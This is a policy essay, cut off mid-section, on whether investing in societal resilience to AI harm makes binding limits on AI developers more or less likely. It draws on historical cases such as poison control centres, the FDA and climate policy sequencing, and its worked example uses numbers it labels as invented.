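# Does investing in resilience to AI harm make stronger AI regulation more likely?

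## What the argument claims, and against what

Restrictive AI regulation means binding limits on what AI developers may train, deploy or release. Resilience investment is public spending to help a society withstand harm, for example on disease surveillance, hardened infrastructure and agencies that respond to incidents. Advocates of resilience usually present the two as complements, because limits reduce the number of dangerous systems and preparation reduces the damage from those that appear anyway. It is less clear whether spending on resilience makes limits on developers easier to pass, makes them harder to pass, or has no effect.

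### The worry

The fear is that investing in resilience leads to risk compensation, where people take more risk because they feel better protected. A developer may release a model it would otherwise have held back, reasoning that hospitals now keep offline backups and DNA suppliers screen orders. Voters who see the government preparing may stop asking for anything more. Legislators under pressure from industry can then cite the resilience programme they funded as their answer to AI risk.

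A version of this fear appears in *Will AI Resilience Protect Developing Nations*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post argues that better defences in the countries that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) don't give developers a "blank cheque" to release them, because people elsewhere will face the same models without strong health systems, security expertise or competent institutions. It gives no example of a developer or government that has reasoned that better defences at home make release acceptable.

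Resilience can also be used to argue for fewer restrictions on AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists as an advantage of preparation that society could allow more open release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with less harm. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* treats resilience as a competitive asset because firms and nations that cope well with recurring AI accidents could outperform those that do not, including whoever won the initial race to develop the technology. It argues that a durable strategy is less about how models are developed than about how and where people deploy them. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) observes that technology companies have used the word "resilience" in their arguments against regulation. It adds that this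 usage may make the technology seem inevitable and pass responsibility to the people downstream of it.

Taking more risk when protection improves can be sensible. Suppose preparation halves the expected damage from releasing a model, and developers respond by releasing twice as many such models. Total expected damage stays the same, and society gains any benefits of the extra models. Expected damage rises if developers release more than twice as many, or if the protection exists mostly on paper and people behave as if it were real.

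*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay that presents the same framework as Bernardi and colleagues for a general reader, uses road safety as its success story. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, and the essay credits seat belts, crumple zones, airbags, awareness campaigns and enforced speed limits. Protective measures and binding rules can evidently develop together. But speed limits apply to drivers, whose nearest counterpart in AI is the user of a model, and the example doesn't show whether the protective measures helped bring about the rules.

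### The reply

The reply to the worry is a causal chain. When a government spends money on preparing for AI harm, it creates or enlarges an agency. The agency hires people who understand the harm, collects data on it, and gives some officials a lasting reason to keep raising the issue. When legislators consider limits on developers, these officials supply evidence, help draft workable rules, argue for them inside government, and later enforce them. As a result, limits that would have failed for lack of knowledge or support pass and stay in force.

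Experts and data matter in this chain because they add to state capacity, a government's practical ability to learn what is happening, decide, and have its decisions carried out. A legislature can quickly vote to require testing of AI models, but the vote doesn't supply people who can do the testing. Advocates matter because they form a constituency, a group with a lasting interest in a policy and the means to defend it, inside or outside government. The reply depends on advocates for AI regulation in particular. A company with a contract to stockpile vaccines is a constituency for vaccine stockpiles, but it and the officials who run the contract may or may not also lobby for limits on AI developers.

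Timing matters because of the legislative window, a short period, often after a disaster, when a previously blocked law can pass. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that the version that passed was narrower and covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. A disaster can therefore put a law on the agenda without settling its content. If the reply is right, an agency that already has data and workable drafts should get more passed while the window is open.

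### What counts as resilience

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, defines resilience as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harm that general-purpose AI may cause. In its cyberattack examples, multi-factor authentication helps resist an intrusion, and dividing a network into segments helps absorb it, since the infected part can be taken offline while the rest keeps working. Offline backups allow recovery without paying a ransom, and reporting the incident to a qualified body helps everyone adapt before the next attack.

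Current efforts to build resilience to AI harm are uneven. Protocols for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not, and there is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against harm from AI. Individual organisations tend to underinvest because the benefits spread so widely. Spending so far has been modest. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and has no regulatory powers, awarded seed grants totalling up to £4 million for projects to safeguard societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. So little spending on resilience leaves few political effects to observe, so much of the evidence has to come from older fields such as cybersecurity and biodefence.

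The definition of resilience is also broad. Bengio and colleagues list third-party audits before deployment and legal liability for undisclosed synthetic content as resilience measures. Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, go further and include "transformative capacity", which can involve fundamental institutional change. If resilience is defined this broadly, a law restricting AI developers counts as resilience, and the claim that resilience leads to regulation becomes true by definition.

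Bernardi and colleagues draw the line in a more useful place. They trace harm from AI through five steps: someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider impact follows. Measures aimed at development or diffusion are "capability-modifying", since they change which AI exists or who can get it. Adaptation takes all that as given and works on the later steps:

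- **Avoidance** makes harmful use more difficult or more costly. Against spear phishing (fraudulent email tailored to its victim), a company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find.
- **Defence** keeps the use from succeeding. The company trains staff to recognise such emails and lets very few people open its most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage once an attacker is in. False documents on the company's servers, for instance, make the stolen material less useful to a buyer.

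These authors define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting, through a repeated cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, and implementing and measuring them. We can then test whether public spending on avoidance, defence and remedy raises the chance of binding capability-modifying measures, which is the point in dispute.

Bernardi and colleagues' framework gives one reason to think that investing in resilience might make stronger regulation more likely. Its cycle begins with information about what AI can do, much of which developers hold. The material they list for planning adaptation includes reports of computing power used, registration of large training runs, tests for dangerous capabilities, aggregate usage statistics and incident reports. An agency responsible for preparing therefore has its own reasons to want disclosure from developers, though it won't necessarily want them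 to stop anything.

### What preparation would teach a government about AI

How much a government learns about AI depends on which resilience measures it builds. A biosurveillance network that sequences genetic material from wastewater to catch outbreaks early could reveal that a pathogen is spreading, where, and perhaps whether its genome looks engineered. It would reveal almost nothing about AI, because a water sample carries no trace of a chatbot that may have helped someone make the pathogen. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI's causal role in harm is often indirect and diffuse. In this case, investigators would need a suspect's computer or a developer's logs to establish that role.

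A government can learn much more about AI from hardening infrastructure if the hardening uses AI. The US research agencies DARPA (defence) and ARPA-H (health) anticipated AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, and invested in protecting infrastructure through the AI Cyber Challenge. In this competition, leading AI companies work with the government to build systems that secure critical software. The organisers see directly which flaws the systems can find and repair, and attackers can use the same ability to find flaws. Backup generators for a hospital protect patients just as surely, but the government learns nothing about AI from installing them.

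Incident response is the resilience measure that bears most directly on developers' conduct. A team that restores a hospital's records after a ransomware attack can also preserve the evidence. Over many cases, it might establish whether an AI agent carried out the intrusion, which model was used, and whether the attackers had removed its safeguards. The European Union already has a version of this for developers. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed a code of practice under which they track serious incidents and report them to the EU AI Office. This information is relevant to what a developer should have done differently, but it becomes available only after the harm has occurred.

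### A ladder of restrictiveness

"Stronger AI regulation" can mean anything from a voluntary testing agreement to an order to stop a training run. The measures below are listed from least to most restrictive.

| Rung | What the developer must do | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing; it may admit official testers | Testers worth admitting |
| Disclosure | Publish or hand over facts about models and safeguards | Staff who can read them critically |
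| Mandatory incident reporting | Report serious failures and misuse | A definition of an incident, an office to receive reports, penalties for silence |
| Mandatory testing before release | Submit the model and wait for the result | Trusted tests and authority to delay a release |
| Licensing | Obtain permission to train or release | Grounds for refusal and the power to revoke |
| Power to halt training | Stop on command | Knowledge of where AI chips are, monitoring of data centres, usually verification abroad |

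Restrictive AI regulation, strictly defined, begins at the fourth rung. Disclosure and incident-reporting laws require developers to report information but don't limit what they can train or release.

Evidence that an agency helped with a reporting law is weak evidence that it would help with a licensing law. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that to halt dangerous training, governments would have to track chips, gather large clusters of them into monitored data centres, restrict some research, and let rival states verify all of it. Disease surveillance and grid protection don't produce the information needed for any of this. Regulators would also have to halt training before there is any incident to report, because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, and nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy of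 a trained model.

The rungs are still partly connected. Barnett recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks as early infrastructure for later restraint, since a government must know when to act. He also holds that slowing or steering AI development requires largely the same machinery as halting it. But he warns that comprehensive monitoring of training may not carry over to a regime built on legal liability or company reports, and there is no obvious reason to expect the reverse to be easier. If it is no easier, the widest gap on the ladder is between receiving reports and controlling what developers do.

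Politics widens the gap between disclosure rules and licensing. A disclosure rule takes up a company's staff time and causes it some embarrassment, while a refused licence can stop it from selling a product. Supporters with enough influence to pass a disclosure rule may have far too little to pass a licensing requirement, and legislators may consider the matter closed once they have passed the disclosure rule.

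### Three positions

On the *capacity view*, preparation builds state capacity and a constituency, and these make binding limits more likely. On the *replacement view*, preparation may build competent agencies, but limits don't follow, because preparation reduces the demand for them or is a better policy. Kapoor and Narayanan think it is the better policy, and favour resilience over restrictions on what companies can release. On the *decay view*, the agencies may come to serve the industry they deal with, lose their vigilance, or lose their budgets before there is a chance to pass legislation.

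All three views could be true of one agency at different times. The agency might help to pass an incident-reporting law in its early years, later give legislators a reason to put off licensing, and then lose half its staff after an election. Telling the views apart in a real case requires knowing how strong the law was, whether its sponsors relied on the agency's people and data, and whether the agency asked for the power to compel or preferred to do without it.

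## The case that preparing for AI harm makes regulation easier

The capacity view relies on what political scientists call policy feedback, in which an existing policy changes the interests, resources and beliefs that shape later policy. In *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992), Theda Skocpol traced this process in US government pensions for Union veterans of the Civil War. Veterans organised to defend and enlarge the programme, Congress kept widening eligibility, and by 1910 more than a quarter of American men aged 65 or over drew a pension. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) distinguished two ways this happens. A policy distributes money, skills and incentives, so groups form around it and officials learn how to run it. It also changes what people believe about a problem and about the government's competence to handle it.

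The veterans' pensions also discouraged later legislation. Many reformers of the early twentieth century saw them as a corrupt patronage scheme and concluded that the federal government could not run general old-age pensions honestly. An AI incident agency that mishandled its first crisis could make legislators similarly unwilling to trust it with licensing.

Advocates of the capacity view expect investment in resilience to make stronger regulation more likely because it brings expert staff, monitoring data, officials who ask for more power, and legal duties that legislators can extend.

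### Officials who understand the technology

A regulator usually knows less about an industry than the companies in it do. Howell (2024) adds in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* that AI makes this worse because even developers are still learning what their systems can do.

Preparing for AI harm narrows the gap in technical knowledge between officials and AI developers, because officials have to work with the technology to prepare for it. Suppose a government team protects hospital networks and tests AI models by having them attack a copy of one. If a developer reports that its new model failed to complete such an attack, the team knows to ask which software tools the testers gave the model, how many attempts it had, and at which step it failed. The team can also help draft the rule. It knows that a developer could satisfy a bare requirement to test for cyber capability by running a weak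 test, so it would specify the tools and the number of attempts.

The fullest version of this argument for AI comes from Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They proposed that governments continuously measure AI systems' capabilities and effects. Universities or contractors could do some of the work, but governments would set the objectives and keep the core datasets and search tools. Running the programme in-house would train public servants who could then advise other departments and design new rules from direct knowledge of the systems. Without such a programme, Whittlestone and Clark predicted, new products would catch policymakers by surprise and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking", and companies would fund measurement schemes that served their own commercial interests. The EU had just proposed an AI law that required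 checks on high-risk systems, and they worried that industry could end up assessing itself if governments took no part in defining those checks.

This is a good argument that expertise improves rules, but a weaker one that it leads to more of them, because an official who understands a technology well can also explain to a legislature why a proposed restriction won't work. Whittlestone and Clark expected monitoring to help governments regulate faster, but also to give them ways to intervene earlier and with a lighter touch than regulation. Clark worked at the AI developer Anthropic when the paper appeared, and developers have an obvious reason to like lighter interventions.

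### Data on harm, thresholds and breaches

Monitoring data can help a regulator at three stages. Before there is a law, the data can establish that a harm is occurring and how often. While legislators are drafting the law, the data can help them decide where to set a threshold. Once the law is in force, the data show who has broken it.

Facial recognition is a small example. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and two other companies, and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM responded by updating its system. The project had built on a dataset and methods from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and published its findings with 1,200 pages of technical analysis. A legislature that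 wanted to cap the difference in error rates between groups could have used NIST's results to see what the better systems already achieved and which vendors fell short. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to make such audits continuous rather than occasional, because developers keep updating their systems and a system that complies with a rule may stop complying after an update.

This is difficult to apply to frontier models. Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test only what an ordinary customer could buy, and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal work. Such testing could catch a harmful product after its release, but it couldn't support a rule on training or a rule that makes developers wait for a test result before releasing a model.

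Barnett wants governments to monitor AI development much more closely. He argues that they need to know about dangerous systems before anyone finishes building them, and should watch above all for progress towards AI that can automate AI research. He would protect employees who report what their company is doing, since otherwise officials might not learn about a catastrophically dangerous model until after its release. But he admits that the study of how AI could cause catastrophes is at an early stage, and that existing tests often miss important capabilities. The mandatory reporting he recommends is itself a regulation, so a government needs some regulation to collect the data that would justify stricter regulation.

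Preparation also generates data about the society that AI might harm. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* proposes measuring a country under three headings:

- **Vulnerability** covers the background conditions that expose it to harm, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services.
- **Coping capacity** covers what it can do in the immediate aftermath of a shock, with indicators such as emergency plans and medical stockpiles.
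- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

A trial of the framework on Australia, using public sources, turned up plausible gaps in medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and the number of cyber specialists. But the trial had no baseline for "resilient enough" and no cybersecurity index with usable detail, and it often had to rely on old figures. The framework also leaves out loss of control over AI systems, on the grounds that nobody has yet defined it well enough to measure a society's capacity to deal with it.

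Results like these could be used to set limits on developers. According to the framework, if a country scores badly on cyber resilience, a developer might choose stricter tests before deployment and set its model to refuse more requests there. The framework also says that a model with some offensive cyber ability may be a lower priority where the country is "meaningfully resilient" to cyber risks. A regulator that tied its thresholds to such an index would therefore have to loosen them as preparation succeeded. That may be good policy, but it conflicts with the claim that preparation leads to restriction.

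Even very good data can go a long time without prompting action. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its consequences were widely understood.

### The poison control centres

US poison control centres show how an emergency service's records can contribute to a binding law. In the early 1950s, American children were often swallowing medicines and cleaning products at home, and doctors frequently could not find out what the products contained. The first centre, which opened in Chicago in 1953, kept files on the ingredients of household products and advised doctors on treatment. Other cities copied it, and in 1957 the US Public Health Service set up a national clearinghouse, which sent product information to the centres and collected their case reports.

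These centres were purely an investment in resilience. They limited the damage after a poisoning but did nothing to stop manufacturers selling poisonous products in bottles that a toddler could open. To do their job, staff had to ask which product the child had swallowed, so every case report identified a product. Over several years the reports produced a ranking of products, with aspirin at or near the top. Much of the aspirin was the sweet, flavoured kind made for children.

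The Poison Prevention Packaging Act became law in December 1970. It allowed federal officials to require packaging that most children under five would find significantly difficult to open and most adults would not. Manufacturers of listed products could no longer sell them in the old packaging, apart from a limited exception for households that would struggle with the new kind. This was a much firmer restriction than the labelling law Congress had passed in 1960, which mainly required warnings.

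The law may have come after the records without being caused by them. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017), a paper on climate policy, sets out three conditions for showing that an earlier policy led to a stricter one: there was a barrier to the stricter policy, the earlier policy helped to remove it, and the stricter policy followed as a result.

The timing suggests that the clearinghouse's reports were not enough on their own to bring about the Act. It had been collecting them for 13 years by the time the Act passed, and the importance of aspirin was clear well before then. A technical barrier fell in the late 1960s. Henri Breault, a paediatrician who ran a poison control centre in Windsor, Ontario, promoted a cap that had to be pressed down and turned, and large falls in child poisonings were reported in trials there and in Washington State. Legislators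 could now require something that existed and worked. The politics had also changed, giving a packaging bill a much better chance than it would have had ten years earlier. Congress had passed laws on car safety and dangerous toys in 1966, and a national commission on product safety was at work from 1968 to 1970.

It is also unclear how much less legislators would have known without the centres. Death certificates already recorded fatal poisonings, and paediatricians saw the cases themselves. The centres added the names of the products and the far more numerous cases in which the child survived.

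The records are more likely to have shaped the content of the law. The Act lets officials set a packaging standard only where the hazard to children justifies it, and requires them to consider the available data on accidental ingestions and resulting injuries. Officials would have struggled to meet that condition without a record of which products children were swallowing. Aspirin was the first major drug to which they applied the requirement, in 1972. On this evidence, the centres made the law precise and usable, but they did not create the opportunity to legislate and probably did not get the bill passed. At least one man who ran a centre also helped to supply the technology the law depended on.

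An AI incident agency would resemble a poison centre only if it too had to identify the product involved. A doctor can't treat a poisoned child properly without knowing what the child took, so treatment itself produced the information that made poison records so useful to regulators. But a technician can often restore a hospital's records without knowing which AI model, if any, helped the attacker. An AI agency would therefore have to seek out that information separately, which would require a budget and legal authority.

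### Agencies that ask for more power

Government agencies sometimes campaign for their own powers. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Daniel Carpenter studied how they succeed, using the history of three US departments between 1862 and 1928. He calls an agency autonomous when politicians let its officials pursue the policies those officials favour, including ones the politicians would not have chosen. Politicians do this because the agency has a reputation for doing something valuable that nobody else can do, and because its supporters are so varied that opposing it would be politically damaging. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gained this autonomy, but the Department of the Interior, on Carpenter's account, largely failed to.

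One of his cases comes close to the kind of evidence that would support the capacity view. Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, could study adulterated food but had no power over its manufacturers. His laboratory began publishing studies of it in the 1880s. In 1902 he started feeding common preservatives to young volunteers and recording their symptoms, which made him famous. He also built alliances with women's clubs, state food officials and doctors. When Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906, it gave Wiley's bureau a central part in enforcement, the job of examining food and drugs for violations.

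The bureau's successor, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gained stronger powers. Its officials had pressed for a stronger law since 1933, but the bill had stalled. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than a hundred people. A 1938 Act then required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Carpenter's later book, *Reputation and Power* (2010), describes how the agency turned this requirement into one of the strictest approval systems in the world. The episode is close to the ideal sequence for the capacity view, in which experienced officials already have a bill when a disaster happens, and a requirement to test before release follows. However, the FDA was already a regulator in 1937 and had been prosecuting companies for decades, so a body that only advises and responds would start with less authority.

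An agency that prepares for AI harm would want information from developers, and it might also want the power to delay a model's release. Suppose a developer has built a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and the agency that protects power stations and hospitals knows that their operators need three months to install repairs. If the model goes on sale next week, attackers will have it before the repairs are installed, so delaying the release would give the operators time to finish. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release their most capable models in stages to give society longer to adapt. An agency that had repeatedly been given too little notice would have a practical case for making such delays compulsory, which would reach the fourth rung of the ladder, where restrictive AI regulation begins.

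The agency's allies might also push for stronger regulation. Hospitals, insurers and electricity companies pay for attacks they did not cause, so they have a financial reason to support limits on developers. Other supporters of resilience have no such reason. An official who backs resilience because it gives the country a competitive advantage, as RAND argues, may think that restrictions would throw that advantage away. Whether the agency's allies help the case for regulation therefore depends largely on which of these groups it relies on when its budget is under threat.

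### Duties that legislators can extend

To create a new legal duty, legislators have to decide whom it covers, define the terms, choose an office to enforce it and set penalties, and opponents can attack each of these choices. When legislators extend an existing duty to a new kind of product or incident, most of these choices have already been made. Pahle and colleagues call this "ratcheting out", where an early policy makes it possible to cover more sectors, issues or jurisdictions later.

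Under the packaging law, regulators extended the requirement from aspirin to most oral prescription drugs in 1974 and to paracetamol in 1980 without needing a new Act of Congress. The most likely starting point for AI is mandatory cyber incident reporting. If a hospital must already report a serious intrusion, a regulator could also ask whether the attacker used an AI model and which one.

This would be easy because the hospital would still make the report and the developer would still have no obligations. To place a duty on developers, legislators would have to regulate a different set of companies, which would bring back most of the arguments that the extension was supposed to avoid. Packaging regulators could extend their rule easily because its first version already applied to manufacturers. The mechanism therefore works best where a resilience law places at least a small duty on AI developers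 from the start. A reporting duty for developers could grow into a duty to report test results, and then perhaps into a duty to run particular tests.

Familiar arrangements can also hinder stronger regulation. In a later article on path dependence, Pierson warned that a society may settle into an arrangement that serves it worse over time than one it passed up, as Pahle and colleagues report. He added that governments rarely manage to switch paths. If companies, lawyers and officials have all organised their work around reporting incidents after they happen, they may resist a switch to requiring approval in advance.

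### Whether one climate policy leads to the next

The best-developed theory of how weak policies can lead to strict ones comes from research on climate change. Legal Planet's *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2018) describes sequencing as an approach in which policymakers identify what would block a stricter policy later and choose today's policy to remove that obstacle. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) argues that early steps should build up groups that will support later ones, because at first powerful companies would lose from climate policy and few would gain. *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015), a paper led by the political scientist Jonas Meckling, applied this to green industry. Subsidies create solar and wind companies, which then lobby for limits on carbon.

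Pahle and colleagues describe four kinds of barrier to strict climate policy, and each has a counterpart in AI:

| Barrier | In climate policy | Counterpart in AI | Would preparation lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Clean technology is expensive | Testing and delay are expensive for developers | A little, if public testers develop cheaper tests |
| Distribution | Existing industries gain from the status quo | Developers gain from early release | Only if it creates supporters of limits |
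| Institutions | Agencies lack capacity or trust | Agencies can't test models or check claims | Yes |
| Free riding | Polluters move to laxer countries | Developers move, or foreign rivals gain | Hardly |

In this model, lowering the barrier that currently limits policy lets it become stricter until it reaches the next barrier. Lowering any other barrier has no immediate effect. Resilience investment acts mainly on institutions, so it should help a good deal if restrictive AI regulation is stalled because no agency could enforce it. If the main obstacle is lobbying by developers or fear of falling behind another country, a government could hire hundreds of experts and still see no new law.

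One weakness of the analogy is that the companies' economic interests differ. A solar company gains when a carbon price makes coal more expensive, so subsidising solar creates a lobby for carbon pricing. But a company that sells protection against AI-enabled attacks gains when there are more attacks, so limits on AI developers might shrink its market. The hospitals and insurers that pay for the harm would be a better parallel to solar companies. Resilience spending doesn't create them, since they already exist, but it might organise them.

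Pahle and colleagues relied on Germany and California, two leaders in climate policy, so their evidence can't show whether sequencing is common. (They published a revised version in 2018 as *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*.) Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, looked for sequencing across the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. They sorted national climate policies into six sectors and eight types, including regulation, subsidies, information, voluntary agreements and carbon pricing, and worked out which type usually came first.

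They did this by counting, for each pair of policy types, how often one was already in place the year before the other first appeared, and comparing that with the reverse. In the United States, for instance, regulation came before voluntary agreements in three of the six sectors, and the two arrived in the same year in the other three. That gave regulation a frequency of 0.5 for coming first, against 0 for voluntary agreements, so they placed regulation first.

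Fifteen countries in the sample had adopted a national carbon price by the end of 2020. Carbon pricing came last in every sector, and in 12 of the 15 countries it tended to come after all seven other policy types. Countries that adopted a carbon price had tried, on average, about 11 more of the 48 combinations of policy type and sector than countries without one in the same year. Countries with more policies also tended to start with a higher carbon price, although this result was less robust.

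Linsenmeier and colleagues do not claim that the earlier policies caused the carbon price. Those policies may have lowered the barriers to carbon pricing, but the data are also consistent with governments planning a carbon price and adopting the other policies first to reduce its impact. A third factor could also have caused both. The association between the number of policies and carbon pricing weakened when the researchers accounted for differences such as wealth and fossil fuel reserves.

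The sample adds to the uncertainty. The study bases the order of policies only on countries that adopted a carbon price, so the order can't show how often a country adopts everything else and stops there. According to the study, several of the largest emitters had reached the stage at which other countries priced carbon but had not done so themselves. The study also leaves out Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Poland, which were among the first to price carbon, because the policy data were incomplete. Five of the 15 adopters are European countries whose carbon price the study dates to 2003, the year the EU agreed its emissions trading system, so one EU decision is counted five times.

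The most important detail for AI policy is that regulation came early in the sequence. In the pooled results for all countries and sectors, it was the first type of policy adopted. The study therefore shows governments adopting many policies, some of them binding, before the one that was hardest to pass, rather than handing out support for years and then moving on to binding rules. A closer parallel for AI would be a government that begins with modest obligations on developers alongside spending on preparation.

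Later work has also questioned how much the early steps achieve. In *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), including Meckling, simulated the US economy under subsidies followed by penalties, and under penalties from the start. Starting with subsidies still required later penalties of similar size to reach the same long-term reduction in emissions, and subsidies alone did little to shrink the fossil fuel industry. The model does not test whether subsidies make penalties easier to pass, but it does mean that politicians who begin with popular subsidies can't count on needing smaller penalties later. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) had already warned in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* that the favoured companies could extract excessive profits and that countries could become stuck with the early policies.

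### A worked example

A simple calculation shows which assumptions the capacity view depends on. Suppose a workable rule on AI developers requires that a legislative window opens, that a law passes during it, and that the state can enforce that law. The chance of a workable rule is then the chance that a window opens, times the chance that a law passes if one opens, times the chance that the state can enforce the law if it passes. All the numbers below are invented.

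| Scenario | Window opens | Law passes | State can enforce it | Workable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No investment | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| B. Investment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| C. Investment, and many legislators think it is enough | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| D. Investment prevents some of the disasters that open windows | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| E. No investment, but the law pays for new staff | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

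Scenario B assumes that critics of the capacity view are partly right and that investment makes the law slightly harder to pass. The chance of a workable rule still rises from 9% to 15%, because the state becomes twice as likely to be able to enforce it. If the official advocates instead raised the chance of passage to 70%, the chance of a workable rule would be 21%.

The gain disappears in Scenario C, where the chance of passage is halved to 0.3, exactly cancelling the doubled chance of enforcement. Someone who believes in the capacity view can therefore accept that preparation makes regulation politically harder, as long as this effect is smaller than the improvement in enforcement. The result is also 9% in Scenario D, but there the reason is that successful preparation leaves fewer windows.

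The comparison also depends on what counts as success. From Scenario A to Scenario B, the chance that any law passes falls from 30% to 25%, while the chance of a law that the state can't enforce falls from 21% to 10%. Someone who thinks even an unenforceable law has some value, because cautious companies will obey it anyway, will find B less attractive than the last column suggests.

Scenario E is perhaps the most serious challenge to the argument for investing early. Nobody invests beforehand, but the law comes with money, and the new regulator hires quickly enough to have an even chance of doing its job. The result is the same 15%. The argument therefore depends on capacity taking so long to build that a government that waits for the law won't have that capacity in time.

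Most preparation would hardly help a government enforce a power to halt training, so the numbers for such a power would be very different. If investment raised the chance of enforcement only from 5% to 6%, the small fall in the chance of passage between A and B would cancel that gain, and the chance of a workable rule would be 1.5% in both cases.

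## The case that preparation takes the place of regulation

In Scenario C above, preparation makes a law less likely to pass because many legislators think they have already done enough. People who disagree about much else in AI policy expect this. Some welcome it because they think resilience protects the public better than limits on developers would. Others want strict limits and fear that resilience will use up the money, attention and public alarm those limits need. Evidence that preparation replaces regulation would not show which group is right about the policy.

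### Resilience as the better policy

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, were replying to the writer Derek Thompson. He had argued that AI's risks could justify "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

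- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate rather than harm that has already occurred.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A limit on releases falls on the company that built the model and on its honest customers, not only on the criminal who would misuse it.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

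An intervention can be extraordinary without all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. A licensing law that Congress passed after ordinary debate and before any major disaster would have the first two marks but not the third.

Kapoor and Narayanan add that a precautionary restriction is more extraordinary when a less restrictive alternative, such as resilience, could deal with the same risk. Every successful investment in resilience therefore makes it harder to justify restricting developers. On this view, a sensible government would deliberately let preparation replace regulation.

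Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical objection is that restriction relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear non-proliferation has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but it is partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no similar chokepoint for AI, because the core techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, and it might end up controlling what researchers can publish. Even then, one breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo the effort, and the damage would be worse if the government had neglected resilience in the meantime.

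Barnett would dispute this, because he treats the specialised chips needed for training as a bottleneck that governments could monitor. Kapoor and Narayanan accept export controls on chips as a modest intervention, but expect the controls to delay wide access to a capability by a few months at most.

The danger of relying on one measure is also a reason to have both resilience and regulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents resilience as an extra layer of defence alongside developers' risk management and technical safeguards, so that nobody depends too heavily on any one of them. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that voluntary testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time. They also count transparency and auditing requirements as common ground with people who favour stronger intervention. They mostly object to licensing and anything stricter.

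Kapoor and Narayanan draw their historical examples mainly from computing. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that every product include a backdoor for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later reversed these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet they came to be used mainly for defense. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet was a painful period, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

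These examples apply poorly to biology. A company can repair its software after an attack, but the first engineered pandemic could kill a very large number of people. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at those points. They suggest better screening of synthetic DNA orders and tracking access to dangerous materials. If a government made this screening compulsory, it would impose a binding limit on DNA suppliers instead of AI developers. Preparation might therefore shift regulation to other companies without reducing the total.

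### Whether success would remove the demand for limits

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires a government that is better at ordinary policymaking than the US federal government now is. Congress would have to pass laws and allocate money, and agencies would have to work together, build early-warning systems and get information to schools, hospitals and power companies quickly. Decades of added procedure and veto points have made this difficult. Restricting AI companies looks easier because a president can do it alone, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act. It is also morally satisfying, because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

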